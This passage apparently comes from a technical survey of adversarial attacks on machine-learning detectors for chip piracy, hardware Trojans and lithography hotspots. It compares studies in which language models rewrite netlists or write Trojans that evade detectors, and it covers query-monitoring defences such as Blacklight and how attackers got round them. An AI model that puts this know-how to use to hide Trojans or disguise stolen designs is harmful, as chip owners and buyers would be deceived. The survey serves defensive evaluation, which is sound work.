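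The language model and reinforcement learning both seem to help. In a test on one OMLA circuit, the full program took 18 rounds and increased the area by 21%. With the language model alone, the attack was about as strong but took 38 rounds and increased the area by 42%. With reinforcement learning alone, the attack stalled with 56% of key bits still guessed correctly. These results are averages of five runs, but a single circuit is weak evidence for a general rule.

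### The cost in area

Extra area makes a chip more expensive. *NetDeTox* gives the area increase for every circuit and language model, along with AttackGNN's increase on the same circuit. The averages below weight all circuits equally.

| Target | AttackGNN | NetDeTox, best model | NetDeTox, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | 62% | 37% (DeepSeek-V3) | 75% (GPT-5) |
| OMLA | 83% | 41% (GPT-5) | 65% (Qwen-3) |
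| GNN-RE | 71% | 14% (Qwen-3) | 33% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Circuits clearly grew less with local rewriting than with AttackGNN on GNN-RE and OMLA. On GNN4IP, the result depended on the language model, and with two of the six, circuits grew more on average than with AttackGNN. The reductions that the study highlights, 25.44% for GNN4IP and 41.04% for OMLA, are percentage-point differences between AttackGNN and the best language model for each target.

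The study states that rewritten circuits were smaller than the originals in 41.9% of all cases, but its figures show this in 47 of 186 cases, or 25%. The higher percentage matches the share of circuits (13 of 31) that shrank with at least one language model. Twelve of those 13 are versions of one benchmark circuit, c880, which AttackGNN also enlarged by only about 11%. AttackGNN enlarged versions of the smaller circuit c432 by an average of 103%, and NetDeTox enlarged them by an average of 63% even with its best model.

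A thief may not care much about these overheads, since using a stolen design that is 60% larger can still be cheaper than developing a new one. The extra area matters more if the copy has to compete with the original on price, or if the buyer knows how large such a circuit should be.

Zhao and Shamsi had already worked on the same trade-off in 2024, in *Adversarial Circuit Rewriting against Graph Neural Network-based Operator Detection*. Operator detection means finding the gates that together form an adder, a multiplier or a similar unit, which is essentially GNN-RE's task. *NetDeTox* credits their work with reducing area during rewriting but notes that they did not test it against real GNN security tools.

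### Copies made without feedback from the detector

Gohil, DeLorenzo and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach in *LLMPirate*, rewriting netlists without using the detector's output. They first asked language models to rewrite small netlists directly, but the models made logical errors even with a single gate. For example, when asked to replace an OR gate, GPT-3.5 returned a circuit that computes AND.

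The researchers then translated each type of gate into a short formula and asked the model to rewrite it with other operators, for example to express AND using only OR and NOT. A program tested every answer on all possible inputs and gave the model up to five attempts. The correct answers formed a dictionary of replacements, which a script applied to the whole netlist gate by gate. The script takes seconds even for a netlist with more than 150,000 gates.

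For each netlist and language model, the script made 25 copies, five for each of five ways of choosing replacements. Gohil and colleagues submitted the copies to the detector and recorded the similarity scores. They don't state a total number of queries, but using all eight models would take 200 per netlist. They submitted five copies instead of 25 to MOSS, a software plagiarism checker that limits each user to 100 queries a day. Their threat model allows scores or labels, and labels would have been enough, because a thief only needs to know which copies pass.

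With the best model and method for each netlist, copies of all 32 netlists evaded GNN4IP, MOSS and JPlag, another plagiarism checker, and copies of 26 evaded a fourth tool, SIM. Results varied widely between models. Against GNN4IP, CodeLlama-7B succeeded on only 10 netlists and Llama 3 8B on 11. The researchers picked the best copies separately for each tool, so the study doesn't show that a single copy could evade all four.

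The three attacks on GNN4IP compare as follows:

| Attack | Output used | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackGNN | One verdict per five rewrites | Probably about 2,500 for all circuits | 31 of 31 circuits |
| NetDeTox | Similarity score after each rewrite | 9 to 24 per circuit on average | 168 of 186 pairs of circuit and model |
| LLMPirate | Similarity scores of finished copies | 25 per circuit and model | 32 of 32 circuits, using the best of eight models |

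The most successful of LLMPirate's five methods chose a replacement for each gate at random. This suggests that almost any thorough rewrite can easily fool GNN4IP, and that learning may contribute less to AttackGNN and NetDeTox than their success rates imply. Neither attack was compared with random rewrites using the same number of queries, which would show how much an attacker gains from reading the detector's output.

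Published figures for LLMPirate's overhead disagree. Gohil and colleagues report about 50% more gates for most netlists and about 20% more gates on the longest path through the circuit, which limits its speed. *NetDeTox* reports an increase in gates of more than 200% for LLMPirate and an average of 81% to 138% for its own attack, depending on the model. By Gohil and colleagues' figures, LLMPirate, the simpler attack, added fewer gates than NetDeTox. The largest increases were in circuits with many XOR gates, because replacing one XOR gate takes four NAND gates or five NOR gates.

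Gohil and colleagues confirmed with a commercial equivalence checker that successful copies of 31 netlists computed the same functions as the originals. An owner who obtained a suspect's netlist could run the same kind of check and would not be fooled by any of these copies. Equivalence checking becomes harder as netlists grow, so the researchers did not run the checker on their largest ones.

### When the threshold decides the result

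The success rates depend on the similarity threshold. GNN4IP has a fixed one, but Gohil and colleagues chose 0.2 for MOSS and 0.3 for JPlag and SIM. LLMPirate's copies had an average similarity of 0.27 on SIM, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught many of them. A lower threshold would also flag more original designs, especially with JPlag and SIM. Neither tool supports the netlists' language, so they compare netlists as plain text, in which the same few keywords appear constantly.

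Lowering the threshold would not fix GNN4IP. LLMPirate's best copies had an average similarity score of −0.88, and *NetDeTox* reports that almost all its circuits moved towards −1, the lowest possible score. A threshold low enough to detect these circuits would also flag nearly everything else. The network gives almost opposite vectors to circuits that compute the same function, so it has learned very little about function.

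GNN4IP also mistakes unrelated designs for copies. It caught every copy LLMPirate made of a GPS module and the MOR1KX processor, each with more than 150,000 gates. But when Gohil and colleagues compared the two original designs, which are unrelated, GNN4IP gave them a similarity of 0.97. It apparently flags almost any two large netlists as copies, which is the only reason it caught the pirated versions.

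This result casts doubt on one of AttackGNN's experiments. Gohil and colleagues rewrote two different processors, MIPS and IBEX, until GNN4IP classified them as copies of each other, and found more than 100 such versions in each direction after an hour of training. They don't report the similarity score for the unaltered pair, and if it was already high, the rewriting had little effect.

### Fooling a tool that is itself an attack

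OMLA and GNN-RE can help someone steal a circuit design, so fooling them is a defence. A designer who locks a circuit adds gates that make it work properly only with a secret key, and OMLA predicts the key from the structure around those gates. GNN-RE helps someone who has obtained a netlist work out which gates form adders, multipliers and other units. A designer could make both tools less useful by rewriting the circuit before releasing it.

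For OMLA, the best result for the designer is 50%, not 0%. Each bit of the key is either 0 or 1, so a thief who knew that every guess was wrong could reverse them all and have the complete key. AttackGNN's reward takes this into account:

$$r = e^{-5\,|0.5-\alpha|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of key bits that OMLA guesses correctly. The reward is 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls to about 0.11 at both 0.95 and 0.05.

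The reward for GNN-RE is $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ now the share of gates it identifies correctly, so a lower share always earns a higher reward. *NetDeTox* reduced this share to 4.9% in one case. But if the tool made consistent mistakes, such as labelling adders as multipliers, a thief who noticed the pattern could correct some of them. Accuracy that low may therefore hide less of the design than accuracy near chance would.

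The order of events also differs, because someone pirating a circuit can query the detector first and submit only a version that passes, while a designer has to release the circuit before the thief analyses it. The thief can then retrain OMLA on circuits rewritten in the same way. AttackGNN and NetDeTox both attacked fixed networks, which is a reasonable test of an evasion attack but a weak test of a defence. The extra area also matters more for a defence, since an honest designer would pay for it in every chip.

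### Tests of Trojan detectors

Trojan detectors have given very different results in different studies, even before anyone attacks them. Gohil and colleagues gave the published version of GNN4TJ 15 clean circuits and 19 with Trojans, and it flagged all 34. Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, a study of tampering during training, trained the same type of network and measured an accuracy of 80% to 87.5%. In *TrojanGYM*, the original GNN4TJ missed nine of 14 Trojans written by language models and ran out of time on the other five. Evasion results are uninformative if the detector already flags every circuit or misses every Trojan, so a test should report detections and false alarms on unaltered circuits before it reports any evasion.

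The measure of success can also obscure how a detector failed. Gohil and colleagues count TrojanSAINT as fooled when the average of its true positive and true negative rates is below 50%, and AttackGNN achieved this on all 16 test circuits. A detector that finds none of the Trojan gates and clears 98% of the clean ones averages 49%, and would let the Trojan through unnoticed. A detector that finds 50% of the Trojan gates and clears 48% of the clean ones has the same average, but would raise so many alarms that an engineer would probably investigate or stop using it. Reporting the two rates separately would distinguish these failures.

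In the study by Hasegawa and colleagues, the attacker could read the detector's probability that each wire belonged to a Trojan. They consider such access realistic because policies on trustworthy machine learning call for tools to explain their decisions, and a tool could publish its probabilities to do so. Logically equivalent changes to the netlist reduced by up to 61.8% the share of Trojan wires that the undefended detector found.

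The language models in *TrojanGYM* can use the detector's confidence scores to revise a Trojan up to four times. The paper doesn't give a total number of queries, but this limit implies no more than five per Trojan. The language models also have information about the detector's type, so their access is not purely black-box.

The first version of *TrojanGYM*, from January 2026, reported evasion rates of up to 83.33%, and *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* repeats this figure. The revised version reports 68.75% for the best language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 36% (23 of 64 attempts) for all four models together.

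The 36% evasion rate is calculated over all 64 attempts, but in 23 of them the language model never produced a design that passed the basic checks, so the detector had nothing to classify. The revised paper counts these 23 failures as detections in its 64% detection rate. Of the 41 attempts that reached the detector, 23 (56%) evaded it, including 11 of the 12 by Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker's programming errors should not count as detections, especially as they are likely to become rarer with better models.

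The evasion rate for all models rose from 12.5% on the first attempt to 36% on the fourth. A test that gives the attacker only one attempt would have made the detector look much safer. Some of the increase may come from having more attempts, and a control group that revised its designs without seeing the scores would show how much the feedback helped.

The functional checks confirm that the altered design behaves like the original in normal use, but the paper describes no test that activates the Trojan to see whether it works. Some of the 23 designs that evaded the detector might therefore contain Trojans that don't work. A verified success rate would require running such a test in simulation on each of these designs.

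The paper's improved detector combines four networks and flags a design if any one of them does, which raised detection of the 14 earlier Trojans from none to seven. This rule also means more false alarms on clean designs, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

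## What a query costs and how a budget limits an attack

The same number of queries can take very different amounts of time. In Liu and colleagues' black-box attack on Network A, each query took 53 milliseconds, including the running time of the attacker's program. An attacker who changes a large netlist may wait several minutes for each new version before submitting it.

| Part of the cost | Layout clip | Large netlist |
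|---|---|---|
| Making the edit | Changing up to 3,600 pixels from 0 to 1 | Resynthesis, which can take minutes |
| Checking that it is legal | Testing whether nearby pixels are empty | Nothing extra if the tool guarantees the same function, otherwise an equivalence check |
| Running the detector | Probably most of the 53 milliseconds, including the DCT | Seconds or more |
| Being noticed | Depends on who runs the detector | Depends on who runs the detector and what happens after a "pirated" or "Trojan" verdict |

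For a small netlist, the detector takes most of the time. When Gohil and colleagues queried GNN4IP after every rewrite, their program made 18.13 rewrites a minute, or one every 3.31 seconds. With one query per five rewrites, it made one every 0.89 seconds. If a rewrite takes $e$ seconds and a query takes $q$, then

$$e + q = 3.31, \qquad e + \frac{q}{5} = 0.89$$

which gives about 3 seconds for a query and 0.3 seconds for a rewrite. Part of the 3 seconds went on loading the network and reading in both circuits, so better programming could shorten it.

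On large circuits, resynthesis is likely to take most of the time instead. Gohil and colleagues, who worked with circuits of up to 258,000 gates, report that it can take several minutes. At five minutes each, 1,000 rewrites would take about three and a half days. An attacker could shorten this by testing versions in parallel on more computers, unless each rewrite depends on the classifier's answer to the previous one.

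### Queries and private runs

Only a submission to the target can use up a query budget or alert anyone. Simulations and runs of a surrogate or a copied network use only the attacker's computing time, so a study should count them separately from submissions.

An attacker can also use queries to train a surrogate once, then reuse it on many designs. Xie and colleagues' congestion surrogate took about 2,850 queries to train. If a hotspot surrogate took as many and the attacker used it on 1,000 clips, the average would be about three queries per clip. Researchers therefore need to state whether a query budget applies to each design or to the whole attack.

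### Success at different budgets

Let $S(B)$ be the share of attacked designs that fool the detector within $B$ queries each. $S(B)$ cannot fall as $B$ grows, so a success rate depends on how many queries the researchers allowed per design.

The ranking of two attacks can depend on the query budget. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) compared label-only attacks on photographs. RayS, which reverses the change in one rectangular block at a time, needed a median of 328 queries to get within a set distance of the original photograph, while HopSkipJumpAttack needed 3,591. But RayS is poor at finding very small changes, so HopSkipJumpAttack does better when the budget is large enough.

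The table gives rough estimates, based on the counts from earlier sections, of how far each attack on a hotspot detector would get with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries per clip. It assumes 1,600 legal SRAFs in every round and a limit of 20 added SRAFs. It also assumes that the attacker in the fourth row has a good surrogate, and that the attacker in the sixth row already has a version of the clip that passes the detector with 64 extra SRAFs.

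| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: exhaustive search | 6% of the first round | About 60% of the first round | 6 SRAFs |
| Scores: exhaustive first round, then the best 180 | 6% of the first round | About 60% of the first round | All 20 SRAFs |
| Scores: best of 50 random SRAFs per round | 2 SRAFs | All 20 SRAFs | All 20 SRAFs |
| Scores: surrogate's shortlist of 180 per round | About half of the first round | 5 SRAFs | All 20 SRAFs |
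| Labels: testing SRAFs singly | 6% of them | About 60% of them | All of them, plus 8,400 pairs |
| Labels: removing SRAFs from the crowded clip | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Weights: gradient attack | Finished, with no queries | Finished, with no queries | Finished, with no queries |

With a budget of 100 queries, only attackers who start with the weights or a suitable crowded clip can finish an attack. With 10,000 queries, the exhaustive search can add six SRAFs, which was enough for half of its successes on Network B, so its success rate on that network would fall from 93.3% to about 47%.

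Stopping a published attack at a query limit can underestimate the threat, because an attacker with only 1,000 queries would not choose a search whose first step needs 1,600.

### Less informative answers and slower access

A vendor can make attacks harder by returning only labels, which rules out the four score-based attacks in the table. Honest users also lose the scores, which they may want for deciding which regions to simulate first. If users can adjust the threshold, they can recover the scores anyway.

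Rounding the scores is a milder restriction. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, write that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise. For a hotspot detector, the effect of rounding depends on how coarse it is. The search has to lower a probability from at most 1 to 0.5, and needed an average of 4.1 SRAFs on Network A and 7.3 on Network B. Each SRAF therefore lowered the probability by up to about 0.12 on average on Network A and 0.07 on Network B, ignoring any overshoot below 0.5. Rounding to two decimal places would hide very little. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 would hide many useful differences, especially on Network B, but an attacker could add two or three SRAFs at once to produce a larger change.

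An attacker can average out random noise by submitting the same clip repeatedly. Repeating each query a hundred times reduces the error tenfold, but would raise the exhaustive search on Network A from 6,600 queries per clip to 660,000. Noise therefore works best alongside a limit on queries. Giving identical clips identical noise would prevent an attacker from averaging it out with exact repeats.

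Random labels are riskier because, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) points out, they could give the attacker a wrong answer for an unaltered input. In chip design, a random "non-hotspot" label could also hide a real defect in an honest customer's layout.

Rate limits can make a large attack impractical. The plagiarism checker MOSS allows 100 queries a day, and at that rate the exhaustive search would take about 66 days per clip on Network A. Price is a weaker barrier. Feng and colleagues report that online image classifiers typically charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The same search would cost $7 to $10 at those prices, though EDA services may charge much more.

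On many websites, an attacker can get around query limits by opening more accounts. Feng and colleagues needed fewer than 25 accounts to defeat a defence that bans accounts, and Square Attack needed two on average. Extra accounts are probably harder to get for EDA tools, which companies license by contract. But the limit would have to count clips instead of files, because an attacker could put 1,600 versions of a clip in one layout file.

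### Detecting near-identical submissions

Query attacks usually submit many slightly different versions of one input, and a service can look for this pattern. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into short segments and converts each segment into a hash, a code that is the same for identical segments. It uses a selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint, and the service refuses the query if the fingerprint matches an earlier one too closely. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so opening a new account does not help the attacker.

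In tests, the Blacklight defense detected most attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When it rejected every query it detected, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%.

Feng and colleagues then used the refusals to get around the defence. Their program first uses bisection to find the smallest random change that the service usually accepts. It then attacks with changes of that size and tries another whenever the service refuses a query. When Blacklight protected a classifier of small photographs, this method raised the success rate of the NES attack from 0% to 99%, with an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 on an unprotected network. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

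Later defences examine more than the closest match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to similar earlier ones and looks for the branching pattern that an attack produces. This reduced the success rate of Feng and colleagues' attack to 4.08%, from 77.63% against Blacklight. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting all six adapted attacks within an average of three queries.

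Attackers have improved too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack that varies its queries at random and evades Blacklight, which detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. The newer defences have stopped attacks designed to beat older ones, but this is limited evidence that they will last, because Blacklight also did well against the adaptive attacks its designers tried.

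None of these results comes from chip layouts, where attackers and defenders would both face different conditions. Feng and colleagues' method makes larger changes until the service accepts them, but 20 SRAFs cover less than 2% of a clip, so an attacker might find it harder to make the versions look unrelated. But large parts of most clips are empty, so unrelated layouts would share many hashes, and Blacklight would probably need redesigning to avoid constant false alarms.

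### When flagged queries cost more

Some queries are more dangerous to the attacker than others. On a social network, ordinary pictures attract little attention, while each banned picture that the filter flags can bring the account closer to suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

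where $c_0$ is the cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the detector flags. In the existing label-only attacks they measured, 50% to 84% of queries were flagged.

The exhaustive search for SRAFs does even worse. It stops in the first round that finds an SRAF that clears the clip, so every query in the earlier rounds must have returned "hotspot". On Network A, those rounds account for about 5,000 of the 6,600 queries, and most queries in the final round probably returned "hotspot" too.

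A label-only attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. In the earlier example, a clip passed with 64 extra SRAFs, of which only two were necessary. Removing them in blocks took 23 queries, 12 of them flagged. Removing them one at a time takes 65 queries, but the detector flags the clip only twice, when the attacker tries to remove a necessary SRAF. If $c_0 = 1$ and $c_{\text{flagged}} = c$, the costs are

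$$23 + 12c \quad \text{and} \quad 65 + 2c$$

so the slower method is cheaper when $c$ is greater than 4.2.

Debenedetti and colleagues made a similar trade on photographs by replacing bisection with small steps from the unflagged side. A commercial detector of sexual images flagged 79 of 311 queries from their version of RayS, compared with 172 of 225 from the original.

The extra queries can also exceed an attacker's budget. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) calculate that one of these stealthier attacks could make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Under the posting limits of the social network X, the flagged queries would use up about 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. The researchers designed attacks that adjust to the relative costs of flagged and unflagged queries, which improved results by up to 40% in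 some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

In chip design, how much more a flagged query harms an attack than an unflagged one depends on the task. Engineers expect to find hotspots in unfinished layouts, so another one raises little suspicion. But if a service informs the original designer when it finds a pirated design, one "pirated" verdict could end the attack immediately.

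Counting only flagged queries changes the comparison between the attacks on GNN4IP. AttackGNN probably used about 80 queries per circuit, but 89% of its series of rewrites evaded detection, so only about nine queries per circuit would have been flagged. NetDeTox averaged 9 to 24 queries per circuit. If it stopped as soon as a circuit passed, all but the last query for each circuit would have been flagged, and most of its advantage over AttackGNN would disappear.

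### Tools on the attacker's own machine

These restrictions work only if the defender controls the computer that runs the detector. Someone with a local copy can disconnect it from the internet and restore its files to an earlier state, which erases any record of past queries. A skilled user might also remove a rate limit or read the scores before the program rounds them. A flagged query then has no more consequences for the attacker than any other query.

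At 53 milliseconds per query, one machine could make about 1.6 million queries a day on layout clips, or 10,000 in about nine minutes. A budget of 10,000 queries would therefore be unrealistically small for testing a local hotspot detector. Computing time would still limit an attack on a large netlist that takes five minutes to resynthesise, because the same machine could test fewer than 300 versions a day.

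### Normal design work looks similar

A cloud service can monitor queries for the near-identical designs that an attack may produce, but honest engineers submit them too. After finding a hotspot, an engineer may add an SRAF, check the result, then move the SRAF and check again. Chips also contain many copies of the same small circuits, so a single layout can include thousands of nearly identical clips.

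Blacklight relies on honest queries rarely being this similar, and Li, Zhang and colleagues also assume they are typically unrelated. Feng and colleagues measured a 0.2% false alarm rate on varied photographs. A chip 10 mm on a side contains 25 million clips of the size Liu and colleagues used, so even at that rate, one full scan would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

Lee and colleagues try to solve a similar problem with surveillance video, where successive frames look almost the same. Their defence checks whether the scores also depend on earlier ones, as they do when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. On mixed sequences of legitimate and malicious queries, its false alarm rate was 6%, compared with 42% for another leading defence. But an engineer repairing a hotspot also uses each answer to choose the next change, so the scores would follow much the same pattern.

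The number of versions of a clip that a user submits may be a better clue to an attack. A person is unlikely to try 1,600 positions for one SRAF, though an automatic layout optimiser might. A service could simulate the final version of any region that a user has submitted unusually often, instead of refusing the queries. This would catch a hidden hotspot without interrupting honest work, but an attacker could avoid it by developing the clip elsewhere and submitting it only once.

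## Making detectors robust and testing them against both kinds of attack

Query limits do not stop an attacker who has the weights or who develops a disguised clip on another machine, so a vendor can also try to train the detector so that small legal edits no longer fool it. The most direct method is adversarial retraining, in which the defender attacks the detector and adds the resulting clips to its training data.

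### Adversarial retraining

Liu and colleagues retrained Network A, the smaller of their two hotspot detectors, as follows:

1. Run the gradient attack on every training hotspot that the network classifies correctly.
2. Simulate each altered clip that fools the network, and discard those that are no longer hotspots.
3. Add the remaining clips to the training data with the label "hotspot".
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged data.
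5. Repeat from step 1 with the retrained network.

The simulation keeps the labels correct. About 16% of the clips that fooled Network A in the earlier tests were no longer hotspots, and labeling such clips as hotspots during training would teach the network to flag sound layouts.

| | Network A | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspots in the training data | 2,774 | 4,499 | 6,640 |
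| Training hotspots attacked | 2,070 | 3,910 | – |
| Altered clips confirmed as hotspots | 1,725 | 2,141 | – |
| Attack success rate on held-out hotspots | 99.7% | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| Average SRAFs added | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Average time per clip | 8.6 s | 18.2 s | 22.9 s |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Ordinary hotspots found | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Retraining neither reduced nor improved accuracy on ordinary clips. It protected the network better than extra depth did, since the same attack had fooled the deeper Network B on 85.5% of clips. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as a factor of about 3 in both versions of the study, but the ratio of 99.7% to 37.2% is about 2.7.

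Considerable risk remains after retraining. The network finds 72% of ordinary hotspots, but the attack can hide 37.2% of those. If a supplier attacked every hotspot, the network would find about 45% of them, compared with almost none before.

The average number of added SRAFs hardly changed between the two rounds, although the attack succeeded much less often, probably because the averages cover only successful attacks. The attack times are consistent with this, since they rise about as much as expected if they include failed attacks, which use all 20 SRAFs. Retraining therefore protected many clips completely, but the clips still vulnerable after the second round were no harder to disguise than those still vulnerable after the first.

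Liu and colleagues don't give verified success rates on held-out clips for the retrained networks. In the second round, 55% of the attacks on training hotspots produced a confirmed hotspot that fooled the network. In the first round, the figure was 83%, close to the verified success rate of 84% on held-out clips, so the verified rate after one round of retraining is probably near 55%. There is no comparable figure for the final network.

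They generated the training clips with the gradient attack because it is faster, although they considered the exhaustive black-box search more successful. At the average times they measured, the gradient attacks for both rounds would take about a day on one machine, while the exhaustive search would take more than three weeks.

### The missing test of the retrained networks

The 2019 preprint tested the retrained networks only against the gradient attack that had produced their training data, with the same limit of 20 SRAFs and the same 180 candidates per step. The 2020 journal version doesn't broaden these tests. Liu and colleagues write there that they expect some protection against other attacks, including their black-box search, but cannot guarantee it.

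The fall to 37.2% may mean that retraining removed most of the SRAF combinations that fool the network. Alternatively, the combinations may still exist, but the gradient may no longer rank the right SRAFs in the top 180. The exhaustive search, which does not use the gradient, would distinguish these possibilities. At the speed measured on Network A, it would take at most 28 minutes per clip, or less than three days for 150 clips.

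In the journal version, Liu and colleagues tested whether the clips that had fooled Network A would also fool Network B and a new 13-layer network. None fooled Network B, and 10.5% fooled the 13-layer network. All three networks had about the same accuracy, so the researchers suggest that each had learned different features.

The result of zero is surprising because Network B misses 28% of ordinary hotspots and might be expected to miss some of these clips even without an attack. The article doesn't include an explanation. The researchers may have counted only hotspots that Network B originally detected, or the extra SRAFs may have made the network more likely to classify clips as hotspots. Altering the clips further after they fooled Network A might have made them more likely to fool Network B.

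Even so, the result suggests a simple defence against a supplier who cannot query the buyer's detector. A buyer who ran both networks and simulated any clip that either one flagged would have caught all of these disguised hotspots. This would raise more false alarms, because each network wrongly flags 28% of clean clips and together they could flag up to 56%. An attacker with access to both networks could also choose SRAFs that lower the hotspot probability in both. Liu and colleagues mention another possible second check, pattern matching that tolerates small differences, which could recognise a disguised clip as a variant of a known hotspot if the original pattern is in the library.

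### Penalising curvature

Adversarial retraining teaches a network about particular altered clips. Curvature regularisation instead changes the quantity that training minimises, so that the network responds more evenly to any small change. Let $\ell(x)$ be the training loss for clip $x$, and let $\delta$ be a change to the clip. Then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)^{\mathsf T}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$$

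$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient at each pixel changes when another pixel changes. If the Hessian's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are large, the loss curves sharply, and a modest edit can raise it much more than the gradient suggests. The method CURE, which Pan, Chang and colleagues borrowed from image classification, penalises the sum of the squared eigenvalues:

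$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2$$

where $z$ is a random direction with normally distributed components. An image of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels has a Hessian with about 18 trillion entries, too many to calculate. CURE avoids this by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

Instead of averaging over many directions, CURE uses one that is likely to have high curvature, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. This is the direction that a fast gradient sign attack on a photograph would take. If $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training minimises

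$$\ell(x) + \eta\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$$

An attacker can't move a layout in that direction, because it would change every pixel a little. Pan and colleagues therefore replaced $z$ with a direction based on the design rules:

$$z' = \frac{m_i - m_r}{\|m_i-m_r\|}$$

The insertion mask $m_i$ is 1 wherever a new SRAF could legally go and 0 elsewhere. The removal mask $m_r$ is 1 on existing SRAFs, which an attacker could delete. Moving along $z'$ slightly darkens everywhere a shape could appear and slightly fades all the shapes that could disappear. Pixels that no legal edit can change, such as those in the vias, do not affect the direction.

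This direction represents real edits only roughly. Pan and colleagues used a step size of $h = 1$, so the step has length 1 if they used Euclidean length. Inserting the smallest SRAF is a step about 40 times as long. The penalty therefore measures curvature very close to the original clip. It also measures curvature for all possible edits combined, so a strong effect from one SRAF could cancel an opposite effect from another.

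### Results of the design-rule version

Pan and colleagues trained four versions of a detector on 68,565 clips, including 5,012 hotspots. They attacked 400 other hotspots with the group gradient method, allowing up to 20 insertions or removals per clip.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | CURE | Design-rule CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspots found before the attack | 74.3% | 69.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
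| Hotspots found after the attack | 43.8% | 59.5% | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Attack success rate | 40.8% | 44.0% | 23.1% | 18.8% |

The study's headline figure of 53.9% is the relative fall in the average attack success rate, which dropped from 40.8% to 18.8%, or by 22 percentage points. The 12.1% rise in ROC-AUC under attack, from 0.786 to 0.881, is also relative. ROC-AUC measures how well the detector ranks hotspots above clean clips, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

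Part of the improvement came from better ordinary detection. If the attack's success rate had stayed at 40.8% while detection before the attack rose to 85%, the detector would have found about 50% of the attacked hotspots. It found 69%, and the additional 19 points came from greater resistance to the attack.

The design-rule direction did slightly better than ordinary CURE, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap in attack success is 4.3 percentage points, and the margin of error with this many clips is about 6 points.

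The figures for adversarial training are inconsistent. A fall from 69.0% to 59.5% in the share of hotspots found implies an attack success rate of about 14%, not 44.0%. The figures within each of the other three columns are consistent. If 14% is correct, adversarial training resisted the attack best, although it found fewer hotspots overall. If 44.0% is correct, it found only about 39% of hotspots after the attack. In either case, design-rule CURE found the most hotspots after the attack.

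Pan and colleagues also used a weaker form of adversarial training than Liu, Yang and colleagues. Liu, Yang and colleagues added 3,866 altered clips in two rounds, more than their original number of hotspots. Pan and colleagues added 750 in a single round, about 15% of the number of training hotspots. The procedure they describe also has no simulation step, so the changes may have fixed the hotspots in some of the 750 clips, making their labels wrong.

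Pan and colleagues used only this white-box attack, which seems to have been weak. It fooled the undefended detector on 40.8% of clips with up to 20 changes, whereas Yang and colleagues reported 45.5% with three changes on a similar network. Pan and colleagues also do not report simulating the attacked clips. Their results are good evidence that the penalty makes one attack less effective, but they do not show how the detector would perform against a stronger gradient attack or an exhaustive search.

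### Defences for netlists

Hasegawa and colleagues applied adversarial training to a detector that gives each wire in a netlist a probability of belonging to a Trojan. Their attack replaces up to five of the Trojan's gates with equivalent logic. At each step, it tries every permitted replacement and keeps the one with the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{TCD}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{e\in E_t}\big|\log f(x_e)\big|^\alpha$$

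where $E_t$ is the set of Trojan wires and $f(x_e)$ is the detector's probability for wire $e$. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the average log-probability, so a low value means that the detector finds the Trojan less suspicious as a whole. With $\alpha = \infty$, the attack works on the single most suspicious wire.

Their defence, R-HTDetector, trains on a stronger attack designed to hide one chosen wire at a time by minimising only $\log f(x_e)$. This can lower a wire's probability further than an attack designed to hide all the wires together. During training, the program creates these examples from 10% of the Trojan wires in each small batch. They always target the current version of the network, while Liu, Yang and colleagues attacked a finished network once per round.

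| | Original detector | R-HTDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-HUB: Trojan wires found, unaltered | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Trust-HUB: found after the most damaging attack | 42.2% | 78.3% |
| Trust-HUB: clean wires passed | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| TRIT-TC: Trojan wires found, unaltered | 79.2% | 94.9% |
| TRIT-TC: found after the most damaging attack | 32.3% | 74.4% |
| TRIT-TC: clean wires passed | 95.9% | 85.3% |

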